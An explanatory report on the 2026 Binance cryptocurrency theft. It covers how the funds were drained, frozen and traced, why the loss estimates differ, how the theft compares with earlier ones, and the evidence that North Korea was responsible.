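# After the $6.3 billion Binance theft: tracing and freezing the funds, covering customers' losses, and the response

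## What was stolen, and how crypto can be moved or stopped

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. Exchanges let people buy, sell and store digital assets such as bitcoin. Starting at 20:05 UTC, a series of transfers bypassed Binance's normal withdrawal process and drained its hot wallets, which hold cryptocurrency whose signing keys are kept online so that the exchange can pay customers quickly. The transfers ran across ten blockchains, and most of the money left in about 20 minutes. TRM Labs and Chainalysis, which trace funds through public transaction records, both rank the theft as the largest in crypto's history (TRM Labs, *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*; Chainalysis, *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit*, 2026). The FBI blames North Korea, which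 called the claim absurd, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says it’s in ‘very strong’ health after record $6.3B hack*.

Within forty minutes of the main sweep, two companies had blocked about $1.8 billion of the stolen assets. The thieves still controlled billions more, much of it in bitcoin and ether, which no company can block. Some assets can be blocked and others can't because of the way they move, and this difference affected nearly everything Binance, the police and the courts could do afterwards.

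### Holding and moving crypto

When a customer buys bitcoin on an exchange, the exchange usually holds it in wallets it controls and records in its own books how much it owes each customer. When two customers trade with each other, the exchange updates those books and does not need to move anything on a blockchain, but deposits and withdrawals do move assets. A theft from the exchange's wallets therefore does not change the balances customers see, but it leaves the exchange owing more than it has.

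A blockchain is a public record of transfers that lists amounts and addresses. Many independently run computers keep matching copies of it. An address is like an account number, except that it carries no name and anyone can create one. Because the record is public, outside firms could start adding up the Binance losses within hours, and the FBI could publish a list of the addresses where the thieves were storing the money. But access to the record doesn't give anyone control over the funds, so an investigator can watch stolen bitcoin sit at an address for months without being able to move or seize it.

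Moving an asset requires a digital signature. The owner of an address has a private key, which is essentially a very large random number. Software calculates a public key from it, in a way that is infeasible to reverse, and derives the address from the public key. To send an asset, the owner's software combines the private key with the details of the transfer (which asset, how much, to what address) to produce a signature, a short string of data. Computers on the network check the signature against the public key, without seeing the private key, and reject the transfer if its details have been changed since signing. If the signature is valid and the address holds enough, the transfer goes through, whether or not the person who signed it had any right to the money.

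The thieves could rob Binance without stealing its keys because an exchange that pays out withdrawals all day needs a system that signs on request. Binance protected at least one of the hot wallets with multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold a share of a key and sign jointly, so that no complete key exists in one place to be copied. In its initial findings, Binance (2026) described how the attacker gained unauthorised access to the wallet-signing service after a campaign that included fake job interviews and malicious software. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October had already reported no evidence of a leaked private key. On nine of the ten networks, the thieves used standard signed transactions, according to the TRM Labs analysis in EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). The computers on those networks treated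 them like any other payment from Binance.

A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment can ask the receiving bank to hold or return the money, and staff at both banks can correct their ledgers. Bitcoin has no equivalent. The sender broadcasts a transfer to the network, where it stays pending until the network's computers confirm it and add it to the record. The transfer is then final. No bank can reverse it, and the money comes back only if whoever controls the new address signs another transfer. The last unauthorised payment out of Binance, of 2,961.9 ether, became final at 23:56 UTC, after the alarm had sounded and nearly four hours after the first transfers. The thieves had broadcast it earlier, and it had been pending since then.

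Money kept leaving after Binance suspended withdrawals because the suspension closed only the exchange's own payment system. The thieves had arranged a second way out on Ethereum, the blockchain whose native currency is ether. A feature called EIP-7702 lets an Ethereum account give some of its powers to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The thieves submitted 50 signing transactions through the signing service to give their own contract partial control over a Binance hot wallet. Those permissions were recorded on the public blockchain, so they kept working regardless of what Binance switched off in its own systems.

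To cancel them Binance had to get a new signed instruction onto the blockchain. Multi-party computation now got in its way, since there was no single key with which an engineer could sign at once, and the team had to devise a special procedure. It cleared the delegation at 00:10 UTC on 30 October. (Accounts differ on how much of the exchange closed. The notice of 30 October announced a suspension of deposits as well as withdrawals, while Malinga (2026), in *Binance resumes withdrawals after crypto heist*, reported that deposits stayed open throughout.)

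### Assets with an issuer and assets without one

A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. A company issues it and backs its value. Tether issues USDT, and Circle issues USDC. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, the token's smart contract records how much each address holds and lets the issuer put addresses on a blocklist. The contract then rejects any attempt to send the token from a blocklisted address. The thief's private key still produces valid signatures, and the tokens remain visible at the thief's address, but the thief cannot move them.

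Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on TRM Labs' figures, compares this to a bank freezing an account. Tether acted 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle three minutes after that. The block covers only the issuer's own token, so the thief can still spend any ether at the same address.

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so no company can freeze them by adding an address to a blocklist. TRM Labs estimated shortly after the theft that about $2.4 billion of the stolen assets had no issuer. Thieves therefore have a reason to exchange assets that have an issuer for ones that don't, before the issuer acts. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI had observed the thieves converting stolen assets mainly into ether.

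Nobody can stop stolen bitcoin while it sits at an address whose key the thief holds. But if the thief deposits it at another exchange, that exchange holds the key and can refuse to let the money out. Services that swap one asset for another may also be able to turn a customer away. So the FBI's 31 October alert included the thieves' addresses and urged exchanges, analytics firms and the operators of decentralised services to block transactions linked to those addresses, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Several platforms replied that they are decentralised, meaning that software on a blockchain does the trading with no company in between, and that they cannot stop anyone from using them.

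Courts can order people and companies to act, but not a blockchain. In November, Binance obtained an order from the Abu Dhabi Global Market Courts that authorises the freezing of up to $6.5 billion in assets linked to the alleged perpetrators (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*). That figure is an upper limit and does not mean that $6.5 billion has stopped moving. *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (The Rio Times, 2026) notes that the order does not mean the money has been recovered. Such an order is most effective when a company that obeys courts holds the assets. Binance has also been trying to use court orders to reach the stolen bitcoin, and *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) treats this as a test of what the law can do about assets that have no central point of control.

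### Frozen, recovered and replenished

Reports on the theft use several words for money that is in some sense safe, and the words describe very different situations.

An asset is frozen when an issuer or some other controller has blocked its holder from moving it. Freezing an asset does not return it to the victim. An asset is recovered when it is back under Binance's control. Binance can also replenish stolen assets without taking anything from the thief, by adding other assets from its own funds or buying them, so that it again holds what it owes its customers.

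Suppose a thief steals $100 from an exchange. Issuers freeze $45 of it, and the exchange recovers another $1. The exchange then replenishes the full loss with $100 of its own money, so customers can withdraw everything they are owed. The thief can still spend the remaining $54. The exchange is $99 worse off and has a claim to the frozen $45, which it may not win. Adding the $45, $1 and $100 together would give a meaningless total of $146, which is more than the thief took.

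On 3 November, Binance put the assets affected at about $6.34 billion and the assets "frozen or intercepted" at about $2.85 billion, or 45%. In the same update it reported that it had replenished 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October. It had drawn on company resources that already included about $5 billion in the relevant tokens, and it was buying the rest on the market and in private trades. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how much of the stolen money was recovered.

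US legal proceedings add steps between freezing an asset and recovering it. Restraining an asset locks it in place by court order. Seizing it puts it in government custody. Forfeiture transfers legal ownership to the government, which may then pass the asset to the victim. The same tokens can go through each step and appear in a new headline each time. The $1.2 billion that US authorities won approval to seize or restrain in mid-November was part of the $2.7 billion already frozen, so it did not raise the total (Stone, 2026, *Binance Hack Money*). Circle had already frozen the more than $1.1 billion in USDC that prosecutors later sought to have forfeited (Stone, 2026, *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers*).

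Official totals can also combine frozen, seized and returned funds. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) credits the government with helping in the "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of over $2.9 billion. That total doesn't show how much, if any, Binance has recovered.

### Timeline of the aftermath

All dates are in 2026.

- 29 October: Tether and Circle make the first large freezes, within about 40 minutes of the main sweep.
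- 31 October: The FBI publicly attributes the theft to North Korea.
- 1 November: Binance begins to reopen withdrawals, in phases.
- 3 November: Binance publishes its initial findings.
- 12 November: The US Justice Department announces court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion.
- 13 November: Reported date on which Binance completes the replenishment.
- 17 November: Heavy mixing begins, combining stolen coins with other people's to obscure whose went where.
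- 18 November: News breaks of the Abu Dhabi freezing order for up to $6.5 billion.
- 23 November: The Justice Department files for forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in frozen USDC.
- 1 December: Date set for a court hearing.

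## Measuring the loss and comparing it with earlier thefts

Within a day of the theft, five organisations had published different estimates of the loss. Arkham, a blockchain analytics firm, had the lowest, $6.01 billion, according to Whale Alert's *Arkham says Binance hack caused $6.01 billion in losses* (2026). Binance estimated about $6.3 billion, TRM Labs $6.36 billion and Chainalysis about $6.4 billion. Elliptic, also a crypto-tracing firm, had the highest, $6.43 billion. The $420 million gap between the lowest and highest estimates is more than thieves took in a large theft from the exchange Bitget a month earlier, but it is under 7% of the total. Without Arkham's figure, the estimates are within about 2% of each other.

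### Why the totals differ

The estimates differ partly because the organisations priced the coins at different times. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) uses prices at the time of the transfers. By the time TRM reported on 30 October, the same coins were worth about $6.23 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). No money had been recovered in between, so the lower total reflects a fall in prices. A large part of the haul was stablecoins, whose prices barely move, so the other coins must have fallen by more than the 2% difference between the two totals.

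Coverage also affects the totals. An outside firm adds up transfers from addresses it believes belong to Binance, so it can miss a wallet or count one of the exchange's internal transfers as theft. TRM counted transfers on ten blockchains, while Elliptic's investigation covered movements on eleven, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). The thieves may have sent money to the eleventh afterwards rather than stolen it there. Start times differ too. Binance puts the first unauthorised withdrawals at 20:05 UTC, while Chainalysis reports funds leaving from about 20:20. Starting the count late could make a total too low, but Chainalysis's total is higher than Binance's, so the start time can't be the main reason they differ.

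Early counts also tend to grow. Bitget first put its September loss at $351.6 million, then raised it to $387.5 million after counting assets on two more blockchains, Zcash and Tron, according to Crystal Intelligence's *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025, updated November 2026). Arkham's figure for Binance was public by 04:30 UTC on 30 October, less than nine hours after the first transfers, and may have missed some wallets. Some disagreements are never resolved. Crystal puts the 2021 theft from the exchange BitMart at $196 million, while BitMart's own figure is $150 million.

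Binance's more precise figure, $6.34 billion, first appeared on 30 October. EconoTimes' *Binance Sets Aside More Than $6.34 Billion to Cover Breach Losses* (2026) reported the exchange's statement that it had earmarked more than that sum to cover the losses, without counting on any of the frozen assets. Four days later, Binance put the value of the affected assets at about $6.34 billion. Binance has an obvious interest in how large the loss looks, but it is the only one of the five that can check the transfers against its own books, and the analytics firms' totals are close to its figure. The ratios below use $6.34 billion unless otherwise stated.

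### What the thieves took

The stolen assets included 233.46 million XRP, about 18,270 bitcoin, 970,500 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain) and 44.2 million OP (the token of Optimism, a network built on Ethereum). On the Tron blockchain, the thieves took 612.7 million USDT and 46.4 million TRX, Tron's own currency.

That list covers well under half of the loss. The page header of CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) gives prices from around 20 November. At those prices, the bitcoin was worth about $1.07 billion, the XRP $209 million, the SOL $66 million and the TRX $14 million. Adding the USDT on Tron but leaving out the OP brings the total to just under $2 billion. Prices were higher in October, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Most of the rest must be Ethereum assets and tokens on the remaining networks.

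For the stablecoins, the freezes give a minimum. Tether's first freeze covered 971.1 million USDT and Circle's 823 million USDC, according to Novaknown, and the frozen USDC later passed $1.1 billion. (Tether's figure may include the USDT on Tron, so it would be a mistake to add the two.)

Ether is harder to count because the thieves bought more of it after the theft. TRM found them holding over 420,000 ether shortly afterwards, but they had bought some of that with stolen stablecoins. Chainalysis followed one wallet that swapped $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether in nearly 20 minutes, losing about 12% of the value to get an asset no issuer could freeze. Adding the ether they held afterwards to the stablecoins they originally took counts that money twice. The same thing happened with TRX. The thieves moved 120 million TRX through their wallets after the theft, more than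 twice what they had taken on Tron.

### How the date changes the size

The 18,270 bitcoin are a convenient example because the quantity is known and the thieves had not moved the coins by 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Whale Alert (2026) recorded a bitcoin price of $69,330.69 on the morning of 13 November, and CoinLab's header showed $58,410 around 20 November.

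- 13 November: 18,270 × $69,330.69 ≈ $1.267 billion
- About 20 November: 18,270 × $58,410 ≈ $1.067 billion

The same coins lost $200 million, or 16% of their value, in a week. Every $1,000 rise or fall in the price of bitcoin changes the total by about $18 million.

The drop is larger when measured from the theft. At the end of October, TRM estimated that the bitcoin and the 420,000-odd ether were together worth about $2.4 billion. At CoinLab's prices, with ether at $1,596, the same coins were worth about $1.74 billion, more than a quarter less. An article from late November could therefore give a much smaller dollar figure even if none of the coins had been recovered. Binance's obligation didn't shrink in the same way, because it owes one bitcoin to a customer who deposited one bitcoin.

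Rankings usually value each theft at prices on the day it happened. This is a reasonable measure of what the victim lost at the time, and it keeps the order of the list from changing as prices move, but it also makes old thefts look small.

### Earlier record thefts

Most of the earlier figures in the table come from Crystal, whose ranking covers only exchanges. The figure for Ronin, a network built for the game Axie Infinity, is from Fortune (2023). TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) covers KelpDAO, a DeFi service. The KelpDAO and Bitget thefts were among the largest of 2026 before the Binance theft, but neither set a record.

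| Theft | Date | Loss when stolen | Binance loss as a multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox | Disclosed February 2014 | $460 million | 14 | Crystal Intelligence |
| Coincheck | January 2018 | $534 million | 12 | Crystal Intelligence |
| Ronin | 2022 | $625 million | 10 | Fortune |
| Bybit | 21 February 2025 | $1.46 billion | 4.3 | Crystal Intelligence |
| KelpDAO | 18 April 2026 | $292 million | 22 | TRM Labs |
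| Bitget | 24 September 2026 | $387.5 million | 16 | Crystal Intelligence |
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | $6.34 billion | 1 | EconoTimes |

Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains, ranks just below Ronin. It lost about $610 million in August 2021, and the hacker returned nearly all of it.

Mt. Gox was a Tokyo exchange that at its peak handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. Hackers had been draining its hot wallet since 2011, but the $460 million in its entry values the missing 850,000 bitcoin at about $540 each, the price when it filed for bankruptcy in 2014, not at the prices on the days they left. The Binance theft is the largest by dollar value at the time, but the Mt. Gox loss was far larger measured in bitcoin. At the price of around 20 November 2026, the 850,000 coins would be worth nearly $50 billion, about eight times the Binance loss, though Mt. Gox later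 found some 200,000 of them.

Most reports compare the theft with the one in February 2025 at Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange that was then the second largest by trading volume, behind Binance. The attackers got Bybit to approve a transaction that gave them control of a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline, even though several people had to sign for every transfer. They first sent a test payment of 90 USDT. A minute later they moved out about 401,000 ether and smaller amounts of related tokens, and within 14 minutes they were swapping the related tokens for ether through DeFi services. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor five days later.

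Estimates of the Bybit loss also varied. McGrath (2025), in *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history*, reported both $1.4 billion and almost $1.5 billion on the first day. TRM used $1.5 billion for Bybit and called the Binance theft about four times as large. The ratio is between 4.0 and 4.6, depending on which published figures are used. Binance also lost more than the other nine exchanges in Crystal's top ten combined, which lost about $4.3 billion.

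Bybit may not have held the previous record. In August 2025, Arkham disclosed that someone had taken about 127,000 bitcoin in December 2020 from LuBian, a Chinese mining pool (a group that shares the work and rewards of producing new bitcoin). LuBian had never announced a theft, and Arkham inferred it from blockchain records. The coins were worth about $3.5 billion at the time, more than twice what Bybit lost. Journalists who called Bybit the largest crypto theft ever in February 2025 were writing before Arkham's disclosure. If Arkham's account is right, LuBian held the record from 2020 until October 2026, and the Binance theft was about 1.8 times the previous record, rather than about four times as it is when compared with Bybit. Binance is the largest disclosed theft in either case.

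One could also rank thefts by how much the thieves got away with. In a 2022 attack on Binance, a hacker created 2 million BNB tokens nominally worth around $570 million but managed to take only about $115 million (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). KuCoin, another exchange, lost $281 million in 2020 and recovered about 84% of it within weeks. Binance reported that 45% of the funds stolen in 2026 had been frozen or intercepted, which leaves about $3.5 billion. That is still 2.4 times the total stolen from Bybit, but no more than the LuBian loss.

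Crystal's list also shows how the methods have changed. The thieves who robbed Coincheck used phishing emails to plant malicious software on employees' computers, which gave them the key to a hot wallet holding almost all of the exchange's NEM, the token they stole. More recent attackers have targeted the people and systems around the keys. At the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, which lost $308 million in 2024, they posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and sent a malicious coding test to an employee of the exchange's wallet supplier. At Bitget, they used a flaw in another company's security product to obtain internal credentials and issue fake withdrawal commands. The fake job interviews and the signing service at Binance fit this pattern. The Binance theft differs mainly in how much money the attackers could reach through the system they got into.

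### North Korea's share, with and without Binance

On 31 October Chainalysis published figures on hacks it suspects North Korea of carrying out. These hacks accounted for nearly 89% of the crypto that hackers stole in 2026 up to 29 October, against 15% in 2021. Since 2021 they have accounted for $13.24 billion of the $22.34 billion stolen, or 59%. The average loss per attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the figures, notes that the coverage didn't make clear whether the figures include the Binance theft, which happened on the last day counted.

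They almost certainly do, and TRM's separate numbers allow a rough check. TRM Labs (2026) had counted about $1.73 billion stolen in 333 incidents in 2026 when the largest was still the $319 million hack of Liquid Network, a network for moving bitcoin between traders. Adding Bitget and Binance brings the year to about $8.5 billion. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) attributes $7.4 billion of thefts in 2026 to North Korea, which would be 87% of that total. Without Binance, North Korea has about $1.04 billion out of $2.1 billion, or 49%. Only the calculation that includes Binance gets anywhere near Chainalysis's figure. (The sum leaves out smaller thefts between the Liquid hack and the end of October, so the percentages are approximate.)

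The Binance theft raises North Korea's share of the value stolen in 2026 from about half to nearly nine-tenths. It makes up 86% of what TRM says North Korea stole that year. It is also larger than the nearly $4 billion stolen in all of 2022, which was a record year at the time.

The average is even more sensitive to the Binance theft. 이 (2026), in *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정*, reports an average of $185.65 million for suspected North Korean hacks alone. If the total is about $7.4 billion and the average includes Binance, there were about 40 attacks, and the other 39 averaged about $27 million, roughly half the 2021 figure. This estimate combines data from two firms that don't always attribute the same hacks to North Korea. But Chainalysis's own total for 2026 would have to exceed about $8.7 billion for the average without Binance to be higher than in 2021. The tripling of the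 average is therefore poor evidence that the typical North Korean attack has become larger.

The longer trend depends less on the Binance theft. TRM put North Korea's share of losses below 10% in 2020 and 2021, then at 22%, 37%, 39% and 64% in 2022 through 2025, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026). None of those years includes the Binance theft. Excluding it from Chainalysis's total since 2021 lowers North Korea's share from 59% to 43%, still nearly three times its share in 2021.

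Even so, single large thefts swing the yearly numbers, as the Bybit theft did in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 North Korea's share was 76%, all of it from KelpDAO and Drift, a DeFi trading service that lost $285 million in about 12 minutes after the attackers had prepared for months. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that the share had slipped to 66% by the end of June, or $643 million out of $972 million. By those figures, North Korea took under a third of what hackers stole in May and June. The share of a group that makes most of its money from a few enormous thefts will jump around like this, and the 89% would have been very different a day earlier.

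### Among the largest financial crimes?

Chainalysis called the theft "one of the single-largest financial crimes of all time". Barker (2026) went further in the headline of *Binance hack*, calling it the biggest heist in history. Barker's claim is defensible if a heist means taking assets from their holder in one operation and the assets are valued at the time of the theft. Morris (2025) had already described the $1.5 billion Bybit theft that way in *North Korean hackers pull off the biggest heist of all time*. The LuBian theft is a reason to doubt that Bybit's was the biggest at the time, but Binance lost far more than either.

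"Financial crimes" is a much wider category because it includes fraud. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008, cost investors well over $10 billion of the money they had put in. A London court has been deciding who should get more than £5 billion ($7 billion) in cryptocurrency that British authorities seized in a single fraud case, according to Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim*. That sum is also larger than the Binance loss, although it reflects the coins' current value, not what the victims paid. Chainalysis's description of the theft as among the largest financial crimes is plausible, but the theft isn't the largest.

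## Tracing the stolen funds and identifying the thieves

The analytics firms calculated their loss totals by following the stolen coins. They kept tracing the coins for weeks afterwards to tell exchanges and stablecoin issuers which addresses to block, and to work out who the thieves were. Public blockchains reliably show where money went but provide little evidence of who sent it.

### How investigators follow stolen crypto

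Tracing starts from the victim's wallets. Binance knows its own addresses, and outside firms had labelled many of them by watching customers deposit and withdraw. The investigator lists every transfer that left those addresses during the theft. In the four minutes from 20:05 UTC, for example, five Binance hot wallets sent all but the minimum balance of their XRP to one address, according to the TRM Labs reconstruction in Radcliffe. A minute later, assets began leaving on Optimism and Solana. Anyone who looks up the amounts, times and addresses will get the same answer. The investigator only has to judge whether each transfer was part of the theft or an ordinary withdrawal, which isn't difficult when five wallets send nearly all their XRP to the same unknown address.

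Each receiving address then becomes a new starting point. The thieves split the stolen bitcoin into pieces of 1,000 and 100 coins, and these splits are as visible as the original transfers. Tracing gets harder when stolen money mixes with other money. Suppose an address holds 10 stolen ether and 10 legitimate ether, and sends 10 to someone else. The blockchain doesn't record which of the ether sent was stolen, so the investigator has to pick a rule, such as treating half of the payment as stolen or assuming that the first ether to arrive was the first to leave. Two firms using different rules can get different totals from the same transfers.

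Investigators have to infer which addresses belong to the same owner. A single bitcoin payment can draw on coins from several addresses and needs a valid signature for each one, so investigators usually assume that one person or group holds all the keys. This assumption fails for a coinjoin, in which many users deliberately combine their coins in one transaction. An ordinary payment on Ethereum or Tron comes from one address, so investigators look for other links on those networks. A new address usually needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees before it can send anything. If one address supplies the fee money for three hundred others, the same operator probably controls them all, unless the funding address belongs to an exchange paying its customers. Addresses that forward identical amounts at identical intervals also probably have the same owner.

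Stolen funds are harder to trace when they move between blockchains. A service called a bridge takes in an asset on one blockchain and pays out on another, so no single transfer connects the deposit to the payout. Some services write the destination address into the public record of the deposit, where the investigator can read it. Otherwise the investigator has to match deposits with payouts by size and timing. In mid-November the thieves swapped roughly 39,000 ether for about 1,100 bitcoin in small batches, according to CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). That is about 35 ether per bitcoin, so if 355 ether goes into a swap service, the investigator looks for about ten bitcoin coming out soon afterwards. The match is strong if only one payout fits, but on a busy service several may fit, and the investigator may have to guess.

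A trail becomes less certain with each uncertain match it depends on. If it depends on five matches, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the whole trail is right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Direct transfers don't add this uncertainty, however many there are.

Labels connect addresses to people and companies, and they nearly always come from outside the blockchain. In *What is The Coin Laundry investigation?*, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) describes collecting addresses from leaked documents, scam victims, sanctions lists and visits to shops that trade crypto in person. Its reporters then looked up the transactions with Arkham's data and Tronscan, a public site for searching the Tron blockchain. They also wrote scripts to find customer accounts at Binance and another exchange, OKX, that had received funds from Huione Group.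 North Korean hackers have used Huione's Chinese-language platform to cash out.

Tracing can lead to a named person when the stolen funds reach a customer's account at an exchange. The exchange may hold the customer's identity documents, which police can request. But the customer may be a money mule, someone paid to pass the identity checks for somebody else.

Finally, the tracer has to send the labels to companies that can act on them. TRM Labs sent alerts about the Binance funds to its partners through its Beacon Network, so exchanges could hold any stolen money that arrived.

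### What the tracers found

According to TRM's account in Radcliffe, the preparation visible on the blockchain took around 36 hours. It began when the main operator received three small withdrawals from Tornado Cash. This service pools its users' deposits and lets them withdraw to new addresses, so that outsiders can't tell whose deposit paid for which withdrawal. The address that first sends a new wallet money for fees is often one of the best clues to the wallet's owner, and using Tornado Cash hides that address. The thieves then prepared code aimed at two Binance wallets, tried it on a third and moved the money from the test back to their own accounts. The theft began about four hours later. Chainalysis also found that the wallet used to submit the signed authorisations on Ethereum was funded through Tornado Cash.

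The 36 hours don't include the fake job interviews and the break-in at Binance, which left nothing on a blockchain and presumably started earlier.

Elliptic published updated figures on what happened after the theft. The table combines its early figures, which Greig and Radar Digital reported, with its 20 November figures, which come from a later Radar Digital article. "Wallet" here mostly means a single address.

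| Elliptic's count | About 2 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets | About 12,000 | Over 27,000 |
| Blockchains | 11 | At least 16 |
| Transactions | Over 40,000 | About 90,000 |
| Value still at linked addresses | $3.24 billion | $2.35 billion |

The number of transactions more than doubled, but the pace fell. The first 40,000 took less than four days, or over 10,000 a day. The next 50,000 took about 18 days, or fewer than 3,000 a day. Lacsina's *Binance hackers used over 10,000 wallets to move stolen billions* reports that Bitquery, another analytics firm, saw a similar slowdown in the dollar amounts moved within the first week. Bitquery traced $333 million that the thieves had laundered or moved towards services where they could cash out. About $208 million of that moved in the first two and a half days, or $83 million a day, and the rest moved at about $28 million a day.

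But the number of wallets and transactions is a poor guide to how much money is moving. About 32,000 of the early transactions were on Tron, where the thieves spread funds over some 7,700 addresses. From 17 to 20 November they emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets, which held about 488,000 ether worth $860 million. They sent most of it to new addresses in batches of about 12,000 ether, or $21 million each. About 40 transfers of that size could move all 488,000 ether, and they would barely change a count of 90,000 transactions.

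The stolen TRX took a more typical route. According to Elliptic's description in *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026), the thieves sent it through bridges to Ethereum, where they received ether and split it across hundreds of new wallets. By 2 November they had laundered nearly all of it, and the assets that no issuer could freeze were held at more than 800 addresses.

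The value at linked addresses fell by $890 million between 2 and 20 November, but the thieves had cashed out far less than that. On 2 November Elliptic counted about 584,000 ether, worth $1.32 billion, and 18,327 bitcoin, worth $1.42 billion. At the prices implied by its 20 November figures, the same coins were worth about $530 million less, so falling prices account for more than half of the drop if Elliptic used the same method both times. Much of the rest had gone into swaps and coinjoins, and Elliptic saw few signs that the thieves had turned the proceeds into usable cash.

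Moving the stolen money repeatedly had not hidden most of it. On 2 November, Elliptic could still locate $3.24 billion at addresses it linked to the theft, and issuers and others had frozen or seized another $2.85 billion. Together, that is about 95% of Elliptic's figure for the loss. Investigators knew where most of the unfrozen money was, but no issuer could block it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI deputy director, may still be right that recovering more would be incredibly difficult, though she attributed this to how many times about half of the stolen money seemed to have moved.

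Different tracers' counts are hard to reconcile. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 10,000 wallets on 7 November, five days after Elliptic had counted 12,000, and Bitquery's analysis covered nine blockchains while Elliptic's covered eleven. Lacsina warns against combining figures that cover different periods and use different methods. Even one firm's figures can be too low or too high. Elliptic's coinjoin total is a minimum because it counts each bitcoin only once, when it first enters a coinjoin. Its total for THORChain, a decentralised network that exchanges assets between blockchains, may include the same funds more than once, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026).

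### Why fixed lists of addresses fail

Elliptic estimated that in the first days the thieves moved funds to a new wallet about every 25 seconds, which is consistent with its count of 12,000 wallets over three and a half days. On Tron, the peak was 1,300 operations an hour, or roughly one every three seconds.

Many crypto companies check an address against a database of known criminal addresses before they do business with its owner. In the days after the theft, Elliptic warned that an address can pass this check and receive stolen funds hours later. Suppose an exchange checks a customer's address at 10:00 and finds nothing wrong, because the address has never received suspicious funds. At 14:00 the address receives stolen ether, and at 15:00 the customer deposits that ether at the exchange. If the exchange relies on the morning's check, it will accept the deposit.

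A published list of addresses goes out of date for the same reason. The FBI released its list on 31 October, and at one new wallet every 25 seconds, the thieves would have added about 3,500 more within a day. The list was still useful because the largest sums tend to stay at the same addresses. The 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance stayed at 19 addresses for at least three weeks. But idle funds can move suddenly. On 2 November, Muncaster quoted Elliptic's finding that the stolen XRP had not moved since the theft. The same day, someone transferred 233 million XRP to six other addresses.

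An exchange can catch more stolen money by checking each deposit as it arrives, tracing it back through several earlier transfers, and checking old deposits again when new labels come in. But this also freezes more innocent customers' money. Someone who sells ether through a decentralised service, for example, may be paid in stablecoins that came from the thieves, with no way of knowing. The exchange has to decide how many transfers back a connection should count and how large it has to be. If the rules are too lenient, the thieves can get around them by adding a few more wallets to the chain.

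The pace suggests that software was making the transfers. Elliptic also found regular intervals between transfers, preset amounts and repeated attempts at failed operations. Its co-founder Tom Robinson described the laundering as "on autopilot", probably with people overseeing it, and saw no evidence of an AI agent making the decisions. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, told Greig that the procedures were in place beforehand, with the next stage starting when money reached a wallet or when a trading service had enough of the desired asset. An investigator who sees a transfer, works out what it means and telephones an exchange is therefore competing with software that starts the next stage automatically.

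### The evidence against North Korea

TRM Labs attributed the theft to TraderTraitor in an article dated 29 October, the day it happened, and Chainalysis did the same the next morning. Elliptic also pointed to North Korea before any government had. On 31 October, the FBI said in an alert that North Korea was responsible and linked the theft to TraderTraitor. Security companies also track the group as Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces. The FBI had previously blamed the group for other thefts, including those from Bybit and KelpDAO.

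Chainalysis based its assessment on blockchain activity in the hours after the theft. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, explained the general reasoning on 30 October in *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026). Few attackers could carry out a theft this large. North Korean hackers also have recognisable ways of funding their wallets, making test transactions and laundering the proceeds, and they sometimes reuse wallets from earlier thefts. Elliptic had linked one of the wallets that received Binance money to the Bitget theft a month earlier.

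Some of these clues are much stronger than others. Many people with no link to North Korea use Tornado Cash, and any careful thief will run a small test. A combination of habits is stronger evidence than any single habit. But analytics firms have publicly described North Korean methods for years, so another group could copy them. White also notes that the North Koreans keep changing their techniques.

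The Bitget link is harder to fake, because a thief who sent coins to a stranger's address to mislead investigators would be giving the money away. But it only connects the Binance theft to whoever controlled a wallet in the Bitget case, so it points to North Korea only if North Korea was also behind the Bitget theft, as Bitget has alleged. Comparisons with other cases also depend on who was behind them. Elliptic found that the laundering matched what North Korea did after the Bybit theft, which is useful evidence because the FBI had separately attributed that theft to North Korea.

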